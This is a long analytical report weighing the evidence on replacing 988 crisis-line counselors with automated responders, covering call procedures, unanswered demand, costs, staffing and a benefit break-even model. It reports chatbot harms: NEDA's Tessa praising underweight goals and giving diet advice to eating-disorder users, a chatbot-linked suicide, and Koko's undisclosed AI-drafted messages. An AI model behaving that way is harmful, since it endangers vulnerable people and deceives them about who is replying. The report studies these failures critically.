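# Evidence standards for replacing human crisis counselors with automated systems

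## What crisis counselors do and what replacing them would mean

A crisis line is a free phone, text or chat service for people who are suicidal or in acute emotional distress. Its counselors are paid staff or volunteers who are trained for the task but often have no clinical license. An early hotline in the United States grew out of the Los Angeles Suicide Prevention Center, which two psychologists and a psychiatrist founded in 1958 to evaluate and treat people who had survived suicide attempts. Word spread, and people in crisis began to phone at all hours. In 1962 the center piloted a round-the-clock line staffed by clinicians, and it soon turned to volunteers as the more practical choice (Draper, 2024).

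The national crisis line is the 988 Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independent centers that people reach by dialing or texting 988. Some services are considering automated responders, AI systems that converse with people in crisis in place of counselors. Whether that is a good idea depends first on what counselors do, which the 988 Lifeline's written rules set out in some detail.

### One call, from start to finish

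Suppose a man who is thinking about killing himself dials 988. He hears a recorded greeting, a menu with separate services for veterans and Spanish speakers, and then music until a counselor picks up. The wait is typically under a minute, according to *988 Frequently Asked Questions* from SAMHSA, the federal agency that oversees the line. The network sends his call to a center near his approximate location. If nobody there answers within about two minutes, the call moves to a national backup center. The limit for texts and chats is five minutes, according to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The counselor sees only his phone number, and he doesn't have to give his name. If he had texted instead, he would have answered some automated prompts before reaching anyone, so software already handles the start of a written contact.

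Counselors start by building rapport and keep building it throughout the conversation. The 988 Lifeline network calls this active engagement, a deliberate effort to connect with the caller. According to the network's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, a guide to its rules, counselors need that connection to assess the danger accurately and to plan with the caller how to reduce it.

The 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), which binds every center, requires counselors to ask about suicide in every conversation, whatever the caller first wanted to talk about. Counselors may choose the wording, but they must ask whether the caller has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether the caller has done anything today to harm themselves. The policy recommends asking within roughly five minutes, or five to seven messages in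 a text or chat. If an attempt is already under way, the counselor must deal with that before anything else.

If the man says he has had such thoughts, the counselor must assess four things: desire (does he want to die), intent (does he mean to act), capability (could he do it) and buffers (what holds him back, such as a daughter or a friend). The most serious finding is imminent risk, a judgment that the caller may attempt suicide very soon. The 988 Lifeline's definition requires a very short time frame but doesn't specify the number of hours. *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, from the US text-message service Crisis Text Line, defines a texter at imminent risk as someone with suicidal thoughts, a specific plan, access to the means and a timeframe of 24 hours or less. A man who intends to act in three days falls outside that definition, but a 988 counselor could reasonably judge his risk to be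 imminent or not. Evaluators will therefore have to choose a definition before they can score an automated responder's risk judgments.

The counselor spends the middle of the call listening, filling gaps in the story and planning with the caller. In collaborative problem-solving, the two work out together what the problem is and what to do next. For this man, the problem may be the nights alone in the apartment more than the divorce itself. They then agree on a safety plan, ideally written down, of the steps he will take to stay safe now or in a later crisis. It covers his warning signs, ways of coping, distractions, friends and professionals he can turn to, and how to make his surroundings safer.

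A caller may also need help that a phone call cannot give. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers* (2025) requires each center to keep a list of services for referral and review it at least once a year. If the caller agrees, the center must also be able to make a warm transfer, in which the counselor connects the caller directly to the next service instead of reading out a number.

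Most calls end without active rescue, which means sending emergency services to the caller, with or without consent. Counselors turn to it when the risk is imminent and nothing the counselor and caller agree on reduces it. The 988 Lifeline permits a dispatch without consent only as a last resort, when the caller will not or cannot act to stay safe or an attempt is already in progress. A supervisor must be available at all hours to advise. Because the network does not have the caller's precise location, a 911 dispatcher may have to get it from the phone carrier. A supervisor reviews the decision afterwards, ideally within 72 hours. The network has dropped the phrase "active rescue" from its policy, but Mad in America, a site critical of mainstream psychiatry, reported a former crisis line director's view that little had changed in practice.

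Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal*, compiled the centers' own figures. Over fiscal years 2020 to 2023, the main group of reporting centers sent emergency services on 2.0% of calls (38,759 of 1,968,317). They classed 66,209 calls (about 3.4%) as imminent risk. A quarter of those led to a dispatch that the caller had agreed to, and almost exactly as many led to one without the caller's agreement. In a 2007 sample of four centers, one sent help on 0.5% of its calls and another on 8.5%. Some of that gap may reflect who calls which center, and Drapeau warns that centers also record these events differently.

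The last stage is follow-up after the man hangs up. If he had suicidal thoughts within the past day, the center must offer him two follow-up conversations, the first 24 to 72 hours after the call, and try at least three times to reach him. According to Behavioral Health Link's *988 Requirements for Follow Up* (2025), the counselor reassesses his well-being and suicide risk on the follow-up call and reviews the safety plan with him. Follow-up requires his consent.

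### Who the counselors are

Matthews, Holliday and colleagues (2026) surveyed leaders at 159 of the 988 network's 206 centers in mid-2025 for *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers*. Of these centers, 74% used only paid counselors, 25% used both paid staff and volunteers, and one used only volunteers. Some other countries rely more on volunteers. In *Holding the Line*, a survey of 422 crisis supporters at 38 Australian helplines, 59% were volunteers, and 70% had some experience of suicide, through their own thoughts or attempts or through someone close to them.

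The 988 Lifeline's minimum standards require counselors to pass set courses before they take contacts alone, but do not require a degree or clinical license. Each center writes its own training curriculum, which the network's online courses supplement, and the length of training varies. KFF Health News' *988-Hotline Counselors Air Concerns* describes a survey in which most of the counselors who responded had trained for four weeks or less and did not consider their training adequate.

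Practice on the job may matter as much. Matthews and colleagues cite a multisite study in which volunteers, who worked far fewer hours a week than paid staff, had lower odds of engaging imminent-risk callers collaboratively and higher odds of starting an active rescue without consent. In both groups, counselors who worked more hours a week tended to engage callers more and start fewer rescues. The standard "as good as a counselor" is therefore vague unless it specifies how much training the counselor has and how many hours they work on the phones.

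### Telling whether a call helped

An immediate outcome is a change in the caller between the start and the end of the contact, such as sounding calmer or rating their wish to die lower. A follow-up outcome is the caller's state or behavior days or weeks later, such as whether they used the safety plan, went to the clinic or attempted suicide. Immediate outcomes are much easier to collect, since a rater can score them from the call itself, but a caller who feels better when the call ends can be in danger again by morning. Follow-up outcomes are closer to what matters, but researchers can interview only the callers who agree to further contact and then pick up the phone, and those callers may well differ from the rest.

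Preventing deaths is the point of the service, but deaths are the hardest outcome to study because they are rare, even among people who think seriously about suicide. GAO gives over 49,000 suicide deaths in the United States in 2023, against an estimated 14.3 million adults and 2.6 million adolescents who had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is roughly three deaths a year for every thousand people with such thoughts. The rate is higher, but still low, among people whom clinicians consider at high risk. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) quotes Robert Litman, the psychiatrist among the founders of the Los Angeles center, who put it at three or four in a hundred over the next couple of years.

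A study of 10,000 callers could fail to detect that an automated responder had raised deaths by a fifth. If three callers per thousand would otherwise die in the year after their call, that makes 30 deaths, and chance alone would often move the count by five or six in either direction. A rise to 36 could therefore look like chance. Real callers are probably at higher risk than this, which would make an increase easier to detect, but researchers would also want to look at the weeks after the call instead of a whole year, which would leave fewer deaths to count.

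Anonymity also makes deaths harder to trace. To find out whether a caller has died, a researcher generally has to match a name against death records, but the center has only a phone number or an internet address. Even when a match succeeds, weeks or months of other events separate the call from the death. Researchers therefore rely on surrogate measures, such as rated empathy, which are easy to measure and stand in for the outcome that matters. A surrogate is useful only to the extent that it changes with the real outcome.

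### Degrees of automation

Crisis lines can use software at several points, and in the mildest use it never interacts with real callers. The Trevor Project, which supports LGBTQ youth, worked with Google staff on a Crisis Contact Simulator, in which an AI plays a young person in crisis so that volunteer trainees can practice. In *How AI helps volunteers support LGBTQ youth in crisis*, Google describes the simulator as a way to train more counselors and says the service itself will always depend on human connection.

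Software can also score recorded calls. Centers already have people review contacts for quality. Sometimes they use silent monitoring, in which a trained rater listens to live calls unheard and scores the counselor and caller on a fixed form. Human raters can review only a limited number of calls. One center, Lines for Life, uses automated scoring to monitor all of its interactions, according to *Transforming Crisis Center Training and Quality Assurance with AI-Driven Solutions*, a page from ReflexAI, which sells the software.

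An automated system can suggest replies during a live conversation while a counselor decides what to send. In *CARE*, Astrin, Segal and colleagues (2026) present a tool they built with data from Sahar, an Israeli chatline that handles more than 50,000 Hebrew and Arabic chats a year. Sahar's counselors are trained volunteers who often handle several conversations at once, with therapists on duty to guide them. CARE uses the chat so far to draft the next message, which the counselor can send, change or ignore.

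To build CARE, the researchers started with an open language model, Google's Gemma-3-12B, and trained it further on 800 past Sahar chats in Hebrew and 800 in Arabic, all of which the counselors themselves had rated four or five out of five for effectiveness. They trained it to predict each counselor message from the whole conversation before it, then tested it on 200 other chats per language. A second program sorted each reply, the model's and the counselor's, into one of four types: reflecting the person's feelings back, prompting them to say more, suggesting a step, or neutral. CARE's reply type matched the counselor's 53% of the time in Hebrew and 74% in Arabic, more often than general-purpose models that had not been trained on Sahar's chats.

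CARE is sensibly engineered, but the evidence falls well short of showing that it helps anyone. The researchers trained the model on chats that counselors thought had gone well, but those chats may not have left callers safer. A reply that differs from the counselor's may be just as good or better. The sorting program was especially unreliable on suggestions, because the model that labeled its training examples scored only 49% on that type when the researchers checked it against a psychologist's labels. The researchers did not measure whether CARE asks about suicide when it should, and no counselor used it on a live shift. Because a counselor decides on every message, a bad draft wastes only a few seconds, provided the counselor is still reading the drafts carefully at the end of a long night.

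When software sorts the queue, its decisions can take effect without a human checking them. Crisis Text Line uses an algorithm to move high-risk texters to the front. On a night of record volume in December 2017, the algorithm flagged an opening message that reported an overdose, and a counselor replied within 20 seconds, according to Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*. But a person wrongly scored as low-risk waits longer, which can cause harm that goes unnoticed. The 988 Lifeline's minimum standards forbid centers from using risk-based triage to manage capacity.

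The next step is to let an automated responder take the overflow. On the 988 Lifeline, it might answer calls that have waited two minutes and texts that have waited five. When the line launched, Route Fifty's *AI can be a first line of defense in fielding 988 calls* (2022) argued that AI could ease the staffing shortage, but flatly rejected the idea that bots could counsel people on the brink of suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz report a similarly limited proposal, that chatbots might act as gatekeepers who ask people about suicide and direct them to care.

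Under full replacement, an automated system would handle every contact from start to finish. It would build rapport, ask about suicide, judge the risk, make a safety plan, decide whether to send emergency services over a caller's objection, and call back two days later. The 988 Lifeline's current rules do not appear to allow this. Centers may not use an answering service, forward calls to a third party, or have an automated attendant answer calls first. However, these rules address phone menus and call handling, and they could be rewritten to allow conversational AI.

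Overflow and full replacement also require different tests because they have different comparators, the alternatives against which an automated responder is measured. For overflow, the comparator is a long wait or no answer, which is easy to improve on if the person would otherwise have hung up but harder if a backup counselor would have answered a minute later. For full replacement, the comparator is a counselor. That comparison is usually made with a non-inferiority trial, which is designed to show that a new option is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance.

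People tend to take one of three positions on replacing crisis counselors with automated systems. Some think machines should answer where people cannot, because a caller in danger is better off with an imperfect reply than with none. Others think a human must always be on the line, however capable the software becomes. A third group would accept replacement once an automated system meets a set standard of proof.

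## The case for automated responders: unanswered demand, money and staffing

The case for automated responders begins with the people who contact a crisis line and reach nobody. Its strength depends on how many of them there are, why nobody answers, and what it would cost to have counselors answer instead.

### How many contacts go unanswered

The 988 Lifeline received 23.3 million contacts between its launch in July 2022 and March 2026, according to *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) by KFF, a US health policy organization. These included 15.8 million calls, 4.2 million texts and 3.4 million chats. The network received about 277,000 contacts in the month before the launch, and since late 2025 it has often received close to or more than 700,000 a month. GAO found that texts grew fastest between July 2022 and September 2025, rising by 260% to about 120,000 a month, while calls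 rose by 87% to about 460,000 and chats by 23% to about 93,000.

Counselors have kept up with calls better than this growth might suggest. They answered about 83% of calls in July 2022 and about 90% in September 2025, and the average wait stayed between 31 and 39 seconds throughout. Service by text and chat has been less dependable. Monthly answer rates ranged from 82% to nearly 100% for texts and from 70% to 99% for chats, and the average wait for a reply to a text ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes. Written conversations last longer than calls, and some states do not staff them around the clock, so a surge like the one in June and July 2024 quickly produces a queue.

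The shortage used to be much worse. According to SAMHSA's *988 Appropriations Report* (2021), the network could answer about 85% of calls, 56% of texts and 30% of chats in December 2020. Most centers then received between $2,500 and $5,000 a year in federal money and relied heavily on volunteers. The improvement since then came with a large increase in funding and staff, which shows that such a shortage can shrink a great deal without automated responders.

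Still, 10% of 460,000 calls is 46,000 calls a month. Nobody spoke to those callers, so it is hard to know what they needed. GAO counts a call as abandoned if the line disconnects before a counselor answers, which includes people who changed their minds and calls that dropped for technical reasons. SAMHSA's report describes a 2020 sample of more than 940,000 answered calls, in which about 23% of callers had thought about suicide in the past 24 hours and 0.9% of calls involved an attempt in progress. If the missed callers resembled those who were answered, a rough estimate is that the missed calls of September 2025 included about 10,000 from people with recent suicidal thoughts and about 400 with an attempt in progress. Some of these people presumably redialed and got through.

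Most people whom a local 988 center misses go on to a backup center, although its counselors may know less about nearby clinics. Low local answer rates therefore don't mean that most of these people get no response. KFF reports that in May 2026 the share of calls answered within the caller's own state ranged from 62% in the District of Columbia to 99% in Mississippi and Rhode Island. In California, local groups put the response rate for texts and chats as low as 35%, according to the California State Assembly's *Outcomes Review for AB 988 (Bauer Kahan), Chapter 747, Statutes of 2022* (2026). The backup centers work only in English, so they can't take people who ask for Spanish, and GAO found no upper limit on how long a Spanish speaker might wait.

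The closure of a separate option for LGBTQ+ youth and young adults shows how policy can create unmet demand. The service began in September 2022 and received 1,752 contacts in its first month and 69,571 in June 2025, its last full month. It ended on July 17, 2025, when SAMHSA said it had spent all the federal money for the service. Congress restored the funding in its 2026 appropriations and directed SAMHSA to provide specialized services again. In April 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told senators that his department was working on it, but in July KFF still described the restoration only as a possibility. These callers could use the general line in the meantime, so they mainly lost access to counselors with special training. Automated responders could likewise provide an immediate reply without restoring what people valued about the old service.

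Human counselors can answer almost everyone quickly when a line has enough of them. The Veterans Crisis Line, which the Department of Veterans Affairs runs with its own staff, had 1,149 workers in April 2026. It answered between 89% and 99% of contacts each month in fiscal 2025, with average response times of 8.6 seconds for calls and 27.1 seconds for texts, according to Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026).

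### Who pays, and what a contact costs

GAO's *Behavioral Health* (2026) puts the federal money used to build up the 988 Lifeline at $1.6 billion over fiscal years 2021 to 2024. In May 2026, SAMHSA awarded another $255 million to Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that administers the network, according to HHS's *SAMHSA Awards $255 Million to Administer 988 Lifeline* (2026). The local centers depend largely on their states. NRI's *State Mental Health Agency Financing Behavioral Health Crisis Services, 2025* (2026) found that state mental health agencies spent $436.5 million on 202 centers in fiscal 2024, an average of $2.2 million each. Where the agencies could identify the source of the money, 43% came from state funds and 38% from SAMHSA. Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, paid about 1%.

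States may charge a monthly fee on phone lines to pay for 988, as they do for 911. Only 12 states and the US Virgin Islands have enacted one, according to Vibrant Emotional Health's *Report on State Appropriations for the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (2026). Delaware charges 60 cents a line. Colorado halved its fee to 7 cents in 2025. Vermont's 988 service gets a share of a 72-cent fee only after four other programs have received their full amounts. Elsewhere, centers depend on legislative appropriations, which total about $535 million nationwide for 2025-26 and vary widely by state. New York appropriated $60 million for one year. Texas, which has more residents, appropriated $10.88 million for two years and put no money in the trust fund it created for 988.

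A funding gap can open quickly, as in California. The state's centers relied on a federal grant of about $20.2 million a year that was due to expire in September 2026, and the state health department did not expect it to be renewed. The centers said they needed $105 million to operate. The department estimated it would need at least $32 million from the state's 988 fund, but its existing appropriation from that fund was $12.5 million. Calls routed to California centers in the first three months of 2026 were up about a third from a year earlier.

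Estimates of the cost per contact cluster around $80. Vibrant Emotional Health (2021) forecast $79 for the first year of 988, or $441 million in total for the centers, assuming an average contact of 20 minutes, paid counselors with 105 hours of initial training, and a target of answering 85% of contacts within 20 seconds. A presentation from Crisis Now (2023) used a SAMHSA estimate of $82 per call. Dividing the states' $436.5 million by the 6.5 million contacts that 988 received in 2024 gives about $67, but this leaves out the federal contracts for backup centers. California's centers appear to want more. Their $105 million request would come to about $168 for each of the roughly 624,000 contacts the state received in the year to April 2025, though volume has grown since and a funding request is not an audited cost.

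At an average of $79 per call, having counselors answer the 46,000 calls missed in September 2025 would have cost about $3.6 million. Answering that many every month would cost about $44 million a year, about a tenth of what state agencies spent on the centers in fiscal 2024. The real cost would be higher, because the last few calls cost more than average to answer.

Vibrant's consultants used an Erlang model, a standard call-center tool for calculating how many staff a center needs when calls arrive at random. With nine counselors on shift, the average that Matthews and colleagues found, and 20-minute calls, a center could take 27 calls an hour if no one paused between calls. But calls bunch together, so to answer 85% of them within 20 seconds, the center can accept only about 17 an hour. Each counselor then spends over a third of the shift waiting for calls. A center with 50 counselors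 on shift could meet the same target with each idle only about 15% of the time, but just seven of the 159 centers in the survey were that large. In practice, counselors at most centers fill some of the waiting time by answering other hotlines.

An automated responder largely avoids this problem because it can hold many conversations at once, and its spare capacity at three in the morning costs little until somebody uses it. The computing for a text conversation also costs far less than $79, although a service would have to add the cost of testing and monitoring the system and of keeping counselors available for the people it could not help. On cost alone, automation is most attractive for sudden peaks in demand and for small centers at night, when human counselors cost the most per contact.

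### Why centers struggle to find counselors

The best evidence on staffing is a 2025 survey of 159 center leaders by Matthews and colleagues. It asked how many more counselors each center would need to be fully staffed, and 102 of the 144 leaders who answered (71%) described their centers as understaffed. Of all 159 leaders, 89% had difficulty finding money to hire, and about 80% had difficulty recruiting or keeping people.

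These figures count any degree of difficulty, so they make the problem sound worse than it is. Only 20% of leaders found it very difficult to obtain money for hiring, and 9% found it very difficult to staff for the volume of contacts they received. The survey also asked about ideal staffing, which is not a count of vacant posts. Leaders in states with a 988 phone fee reported about as much trouble finding money as leaders elsewhere, but only 25 centers were in such states, too few to show whether the fees help.

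State officials told GAO that counselors leave because the work is stressful, the pay is poor and the hours run through the night. One official said that without federal money the state's centers would have to cut their hours and phase out texts and chats. In one state, a small number of people make the work harder because they may call hundreds of times a week, often hanging up until they reach the counselor they want.

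Crisis lines outside the United States also struggle with funding and the upkeep of buildings. Samaritans, the volunteer helpline for the UK and Ireland, announced in July 2025 that it planned to close at least half of its roughly 200 branches over ten years. Its leaders argued that the branches took too much money and volunteer time to maintain. They wanted volunteers to work from fewer, larger sites, with some taking calls from home. The announced plan did not involve AI, and volunteers would continue to answer the calls.

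### Better than no answer

Supporters of automated responders can make a serious case even if counselors are better. A 19-year-old who texts 988 during a surge might wait 12 minutes for a reply, and by then she may have put the phone away or hurt herself. An automated responder could reply within seconds, ask whether she has already hurt herself, and keep her talking until a counselor is free. For her, the fair comparison is between an automated reply and no reply. If contact with 988 saves lives, as a study of suicides among younger people suggests, then leaving her without a reply can do harm too, even if nobody records it.

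The same argument is stronger for Spanish speakers, who have no backup center, and for anyone who gives up before reaching a counselor. A service that insists on human-quality help for every contact may give some people excellent help and leave others with none.

Supporters also point out that people in crisis already confide in chatbots, and a crisis line cannot stop them by refusing to offer one. Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization* mentions a Belgian man who died by suicide after conversations with a companion chatbot called Eliza. An automated responder that a crisis service had designed, tested and connected to its own counselors might well be safer than whatever app a person would otherwise use. This is a good reason to want better chatbots but a weaker reason to put one on a crisis line, because someone who dials 988 has chosen a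 service that promises a counselor, perhaps after a chatbot failed to help.

Counselors also tire from listening to people in distress for hours, and some of them burn out. Matthews and colleagues cite research in which 18% of crisis line volunteers reported moderate to high distress. A machine's replies do not get worse late in a shift or after many abusive calls, and in some studies readers have rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones. But a fault in an automated responder can recur in every conversation it holds, so it can affect more people than one tired counselor would.

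The argument from unanswered demand is the strongest of these because it requires the least from the technology. A responder that is clearly worse than a counselor could still do a lot of good if it talked only to people whom no counselor would have reached, though that condition is harder to meet than it sounds.

### When the gain disappears

Suppose, using invented numbers, that counselors would answer 90 of 100 contacts and miss 10. Talking to a counselor has a benefit of 1, talking to an automated responder 0.6, and getting no answer 0. If the automated responder takes the 10 missed contacts, it adds 10 × 0.6 = 6 units of benefit.

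Now suppose the machine also takes some contacts that a counselor would have answered. Each of those people gets 0.6 units instead of 1, a loss of 0.4. After 15 such contacts, the loss is 15 × 0.4 = 6 units, which cancels the whole gain. If the machine takes more than 15, callers as a group are worse off than before the service introduced it, even though they all now get an answer.

More generally, if counselors miss *u* contacts and the responder gives a fraction *b* of a counselor's benefit, the gain disappears once the responder also takes *u* × *b* / (1 − *b*) contacts that counselors would have answered. This threshold is very sensitive to *b*.

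| Responder's benefit, as a share of a counselor's | Gain from taking 10 missed contacts | Displaced contacts that cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 units | about 4 |
| 60% | 6 units | 15 |
| 80% | 8 units | 40 |
| 90% | 9 units | 90 |

In the last row, the responder could take over all 90 contacts that counselors were answering before callers were worse off overall. Under these assumptions, full replacement breaks even when the responder's benefit per contact, as a share of a counselor's, equals the share of contacts that counselors answer. Counselors answered about 90% of 988 calls in September 2025 and about 30% of chats in December 2020, so even a fairly poor responder might have improved on the chat service at the time. The case for automation is therefore much stronger on a badly overloaded line than on one that answers nearly everyone, and it weakens as a line hires more counselors.

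The calculation overstates the responder's benefit because it assumes that people who get no answer receive no help, when some of them call again and get through. If missed callers would on average have obtained half of a counselor's benefit that way, and would not call again after talking to the responder, then each of the 10 conversations adds only 0.1. The gain disappears after 2.5 displaced contacts instead of 15. A responder might also help most people a little and put a few in greater danger, which an average would not show.

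However, some displacement does no harm. An automated system may serve a caller who only wants a clinic's phone number as well as a counselor would, which frees the counselor to help someone in danger. Automating such contacts could raise the total benefit, provided the software can distinguish these callers from those who ask for the number because they are afraid of what they will do that night.

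Call routing can cause an automated responder to displace counselors. Callers to 988 wait about half a minute on average, so many of those who hang up probably do so well before the two-minute transfer to a backup center. A responder that took over at two minutes would miss them. To reach them, it would have to answer almost at once, and it would then also take callers whom a counselor was about to answer. A service could reduce this displacement by having the responder talk to callers only until a counselor is free, then transfer them.

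Once an automated responder brings the answer rate to 100%, a legislature short of money has less reason to pay for more counselors and may decide it can manage with fewer. Automated responders could then gradually replace counselors without anyone intending it. At the National Eating Disorders Association, the replacement happened within a few months.

### The helpline that gave way to Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, had run a helpline for more than 20 years. Nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Five or six paid staff and two supervisors oversaw 90 to 165 volunteers, many of whom had recovered from eating disorders themselves. NEDA described the helpline as a source of information and referrals, not a crisis line. But after the COVID-19 pandemic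 began, contacts more than doubled, and many of the people who got in touch were suicidal or suffering abuse. One volunteer recalled a suicidal girl who said she was 11 and whose parents had told her they did not believe in eating disorders.

NEDA's helpline did not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and some people waited 6 to 11 days for a reply. Lauren Smolar, a NEDA vice president, called such waits unacceptable. She also said that the volunteers had no crisis training and that NEDA could not accept the responsibility of relying on them. She thought people in crisis should contact 988. Managers told volunteers that new duties to report abuse and self-harm had increased the organization's legal risk and insurance premiums.

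The staff had proposed a different remedy. Four of them formed a union because they felt overwhelmed, and they asked for adequate staffing, ongoing training and chances of promotion. Abbie Harper, one of the four, wrote that they had not even asked for more money. According to Vice, NEDA refused to recognize the union, and the workers won a formal election on March 17, 2023. The result became official on March 27, and on March 31 the board chair told helpline staff that their jobs would end in June and described a transition to Tessa, a chatbot. NEDA asked the volunteers to stop talking with the public and test the chatbot instead.

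Harper called this union busting. NEDA denied any connection and told Vice that Tessa was not a replacement for the helpline. That statement is hard to reconcile with the board chair's words, or with an email to volunteers the same day announcing a pivot to "AI-assisted technology." The timing gives some support to the union's account of the motive, but the backlog was also real, and both may have contributed.

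*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes Tessa as a program for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not yet have one. It had an introduction and eight scripted conversations on subjects such as media images, exercise and critical comments about one's body. Tessa chose from prewritten replies, and certain keywords could trigger a separate crisis module. The researchers screened out women who already appeared to have an eating disorder and gave them information about getting help, including how to reach NEDA's helpline. NEDA later closed that helpline and directed people to Tessa instead.

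*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a trial that randomly assigned 700 high-risk women to either the chatbot, Tessa, or a waiting list. Concerns about weight and shape fell further in the chatbot group, by about a fifth of a standard deviation at both three and six months, a small effect. Overall symptoms of eating disorders were lower at three months but not at six, and the chatbot made no difference to depression or anxiety. The odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were about twice as high in the chatbot group. These are respectable results for a cheap prevention program. But the trial did not compare Tessa with a helpline volunteer, and the participants were not the people who most needed a volunteer.

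Chan and colleagues had also documented Tessa's weaknesses by reviewing more than 52,000 comments from 2,409 users. One user, asked when she had felt best about her body, answered that it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. Tessa's automatic reply was that it was "awesome" that she could recognize a moment of confidence. In another exchange, a user gave "Don't eat" as her healthy eating goal and received congratulations on her hard work. The researchers replaced much of the automatic praise with neutral wording, and after March 2020 they found only minor errors. They concluded that chatbots of this type were best suited to giving information and holding simple conversations.

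In late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa. She said it told her that she could lose one or two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories (Michigan Public, *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice*, 2023). Such ordinary diet advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. According to Maxwell's account in Morris's *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (2023), a NEDA official at first called her story a lie on social media, then deleted the comment after she sent screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, tried the chatbot and got similar answers. NEDA took Tessa offline on May 30.

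Maxwell used a different version of Tessa from the one the researchers had tested. In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to compose new replies. Cass's founder said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said nobody had told NEDA about it and that NEDA would never have approved it. An earlier warning had come in October 2022, when the head of another eating disorders charity sent screenshots of Tessa recommending "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Cass attributed that advice to the prewritten script, but the psychologist who led Tessa's design denied that her team had written it. Cass also described another unsuitable answer early in 2023, which came from the generative feature.

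Tessa was crude by 2026 standards, so its replies are poor evidence of what a current language model would say to the same users. The fact that it changed after testing is more relevant, because companies still update AI systems after release, sometimes without the knowledge of the organizations that use them. A trial of one version therefore gives limited assurance about the next. A crisis line that bought an automated responder would need the right to approve every update and the staff to test it.

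The helpline's backlog, which left some people waiting a week or more for a reply, also gives some idea of how well Tessa would have had to perform. The helpline gave timely help to 54% of the people who contacted it. If late replies were worth nothing, a full replacement had to provide at least 54% as much benefit as a volunteer to break even. Late replies were presumably worth something, so the threshold was higher. NEDA had not measured Tessa's benefit to people like the helpline's users when it decided to end the helpline. By early June both the helpline and the chatbot were gone, and NEDA was offering a screening tool and a map of resources instead.

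## The case for keeping a human on the line

Many people would object to replacing a helpline's volunteers even if the chatbot gave sound advice. Some think callers benefit from being heard by a person, whatever that person says. Others point to a counselor's duties, the decision about sending emergency services, or the people who would not call if they thought a machine might answer. A good enough machine could overcome some of these objections, but not all.

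### What a caller gets from a person

Someone who texts that he is thinking about dying may feel better partly because another person has taken the time to listen. If so, a machine could send the same messages and help him less, and improving its writing would not make up the difference.

The closest evidence comes from people who have used human-staffed text lines. LaForge, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, interviewed 39 people in Oregon aged 18 to 25 who had experienced suicidal thoughts, 26 of whom had used a crisis text service. Some valued contact with a person for its own sake. One man found a human voice comforting and felt that people listened to him more on the phone than by text. The researchers also cite earlier studies in which users of text and chat lines were more likely to consider a conversation successful when they felt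 the counselor cared about them.

Texters' most common complaint was that human counselors sounded like machines. One woman compared the service to a customer service chatbot. Another participant asked a counselor not to suggest breathing exercises because they did not help him, but the counselor suggested them anyway. A third, Wyn, got little from the replies but found it steadying to admit needing help and to ask for it. A person's presence was not enough for these texters, and Wyn's benefit might not have depended on who replied.

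The interviews can't show how the same people would have reacted to an AI. The participants were a convenience sample, and 85% belonged to a sexual minority. Because the researchers asked about suicidal thoughts over a lifetime, many participants were recalling conversations from years earlier. No participant reported that a text service had made their distress worse.

Koko is an online service where people send each other short anonymous messages of support. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on social media that the service had experimented with using GPT-3, an early language model, to help answer about 4,000 people. The model drafted replies, which volunteer helpers could send or change. Morris wrote that recipients rated these messages higher than ones people had written alone, and that replies arrived in half the time. Koko withdrew the feature anyway, and Morris wrote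 that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them.

Morris's impression that people thought less of Koko's messages after learning of the machine's role is what one would expect if callers care who is speaking to them. However, his impression came from a product test, and he did not publish ratings from before and after people found out. His announcement also caused an outcry over consent. Neville (2025), in *When Help Isn't Fully Human*, writes that Koko rewrote messages without the recipients' informed consent, while Morris maintained that users had known about the feature. Anger at a perceived deception could have lowered people's opinion of the messages even if they did not care whether a human wrote them.

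A cleaner test would give two groups identical replies and tell one group that a person had written them. Researchers can do this with volunteers who are not in danger, but they could hardly justify lying to a suicidal caller about whether a person is there. Studies in which readers rate replies without knowing who wrote them don't test whether believing a person wrote them matters. If callers benefit from believing that a person is listening, an automated service could keep that benefit only by deceiving them.

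The absence of a person may be an advantage for some callers. Several of LaForge's participants texted a crisis line because they did not want to burden a friend, a parent or a therapist, and nobody can burden a machine. *AB 1988* (2026), from California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes researchers who found that many chatbot users value freedom from social pressure and fear of being judged. A caller who is ashamed of what he has done might tell a machine sooner than a person. Whether that makes him any safer depends on what the machine does next.

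### Who answers for a bad call

Saltz and Leibowicz point out that clinicians accept a duty of care when they treat someone, and that the law limits when and how they must act. A licensing board can bar a clinician who fails in that duty from practicing. In a California State Senate press release supporting a bill on AI therapy, Scott Parker, head of the California Psychological Association, listed accountability among the things a chatbot cannot provide.

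The accountability argument fits a psychologist better than a typical crisis counselor, who often has no license to lose. A caller may not know the counselor's name. In practice most of the responsibility already lies with the center, which trains counselors, reviews their calls and can dismiss them. The center would keep that responsibility if it used a machine. It could also store every conversation and check how the system would respond to the same message again, a test it cannot run on a person.

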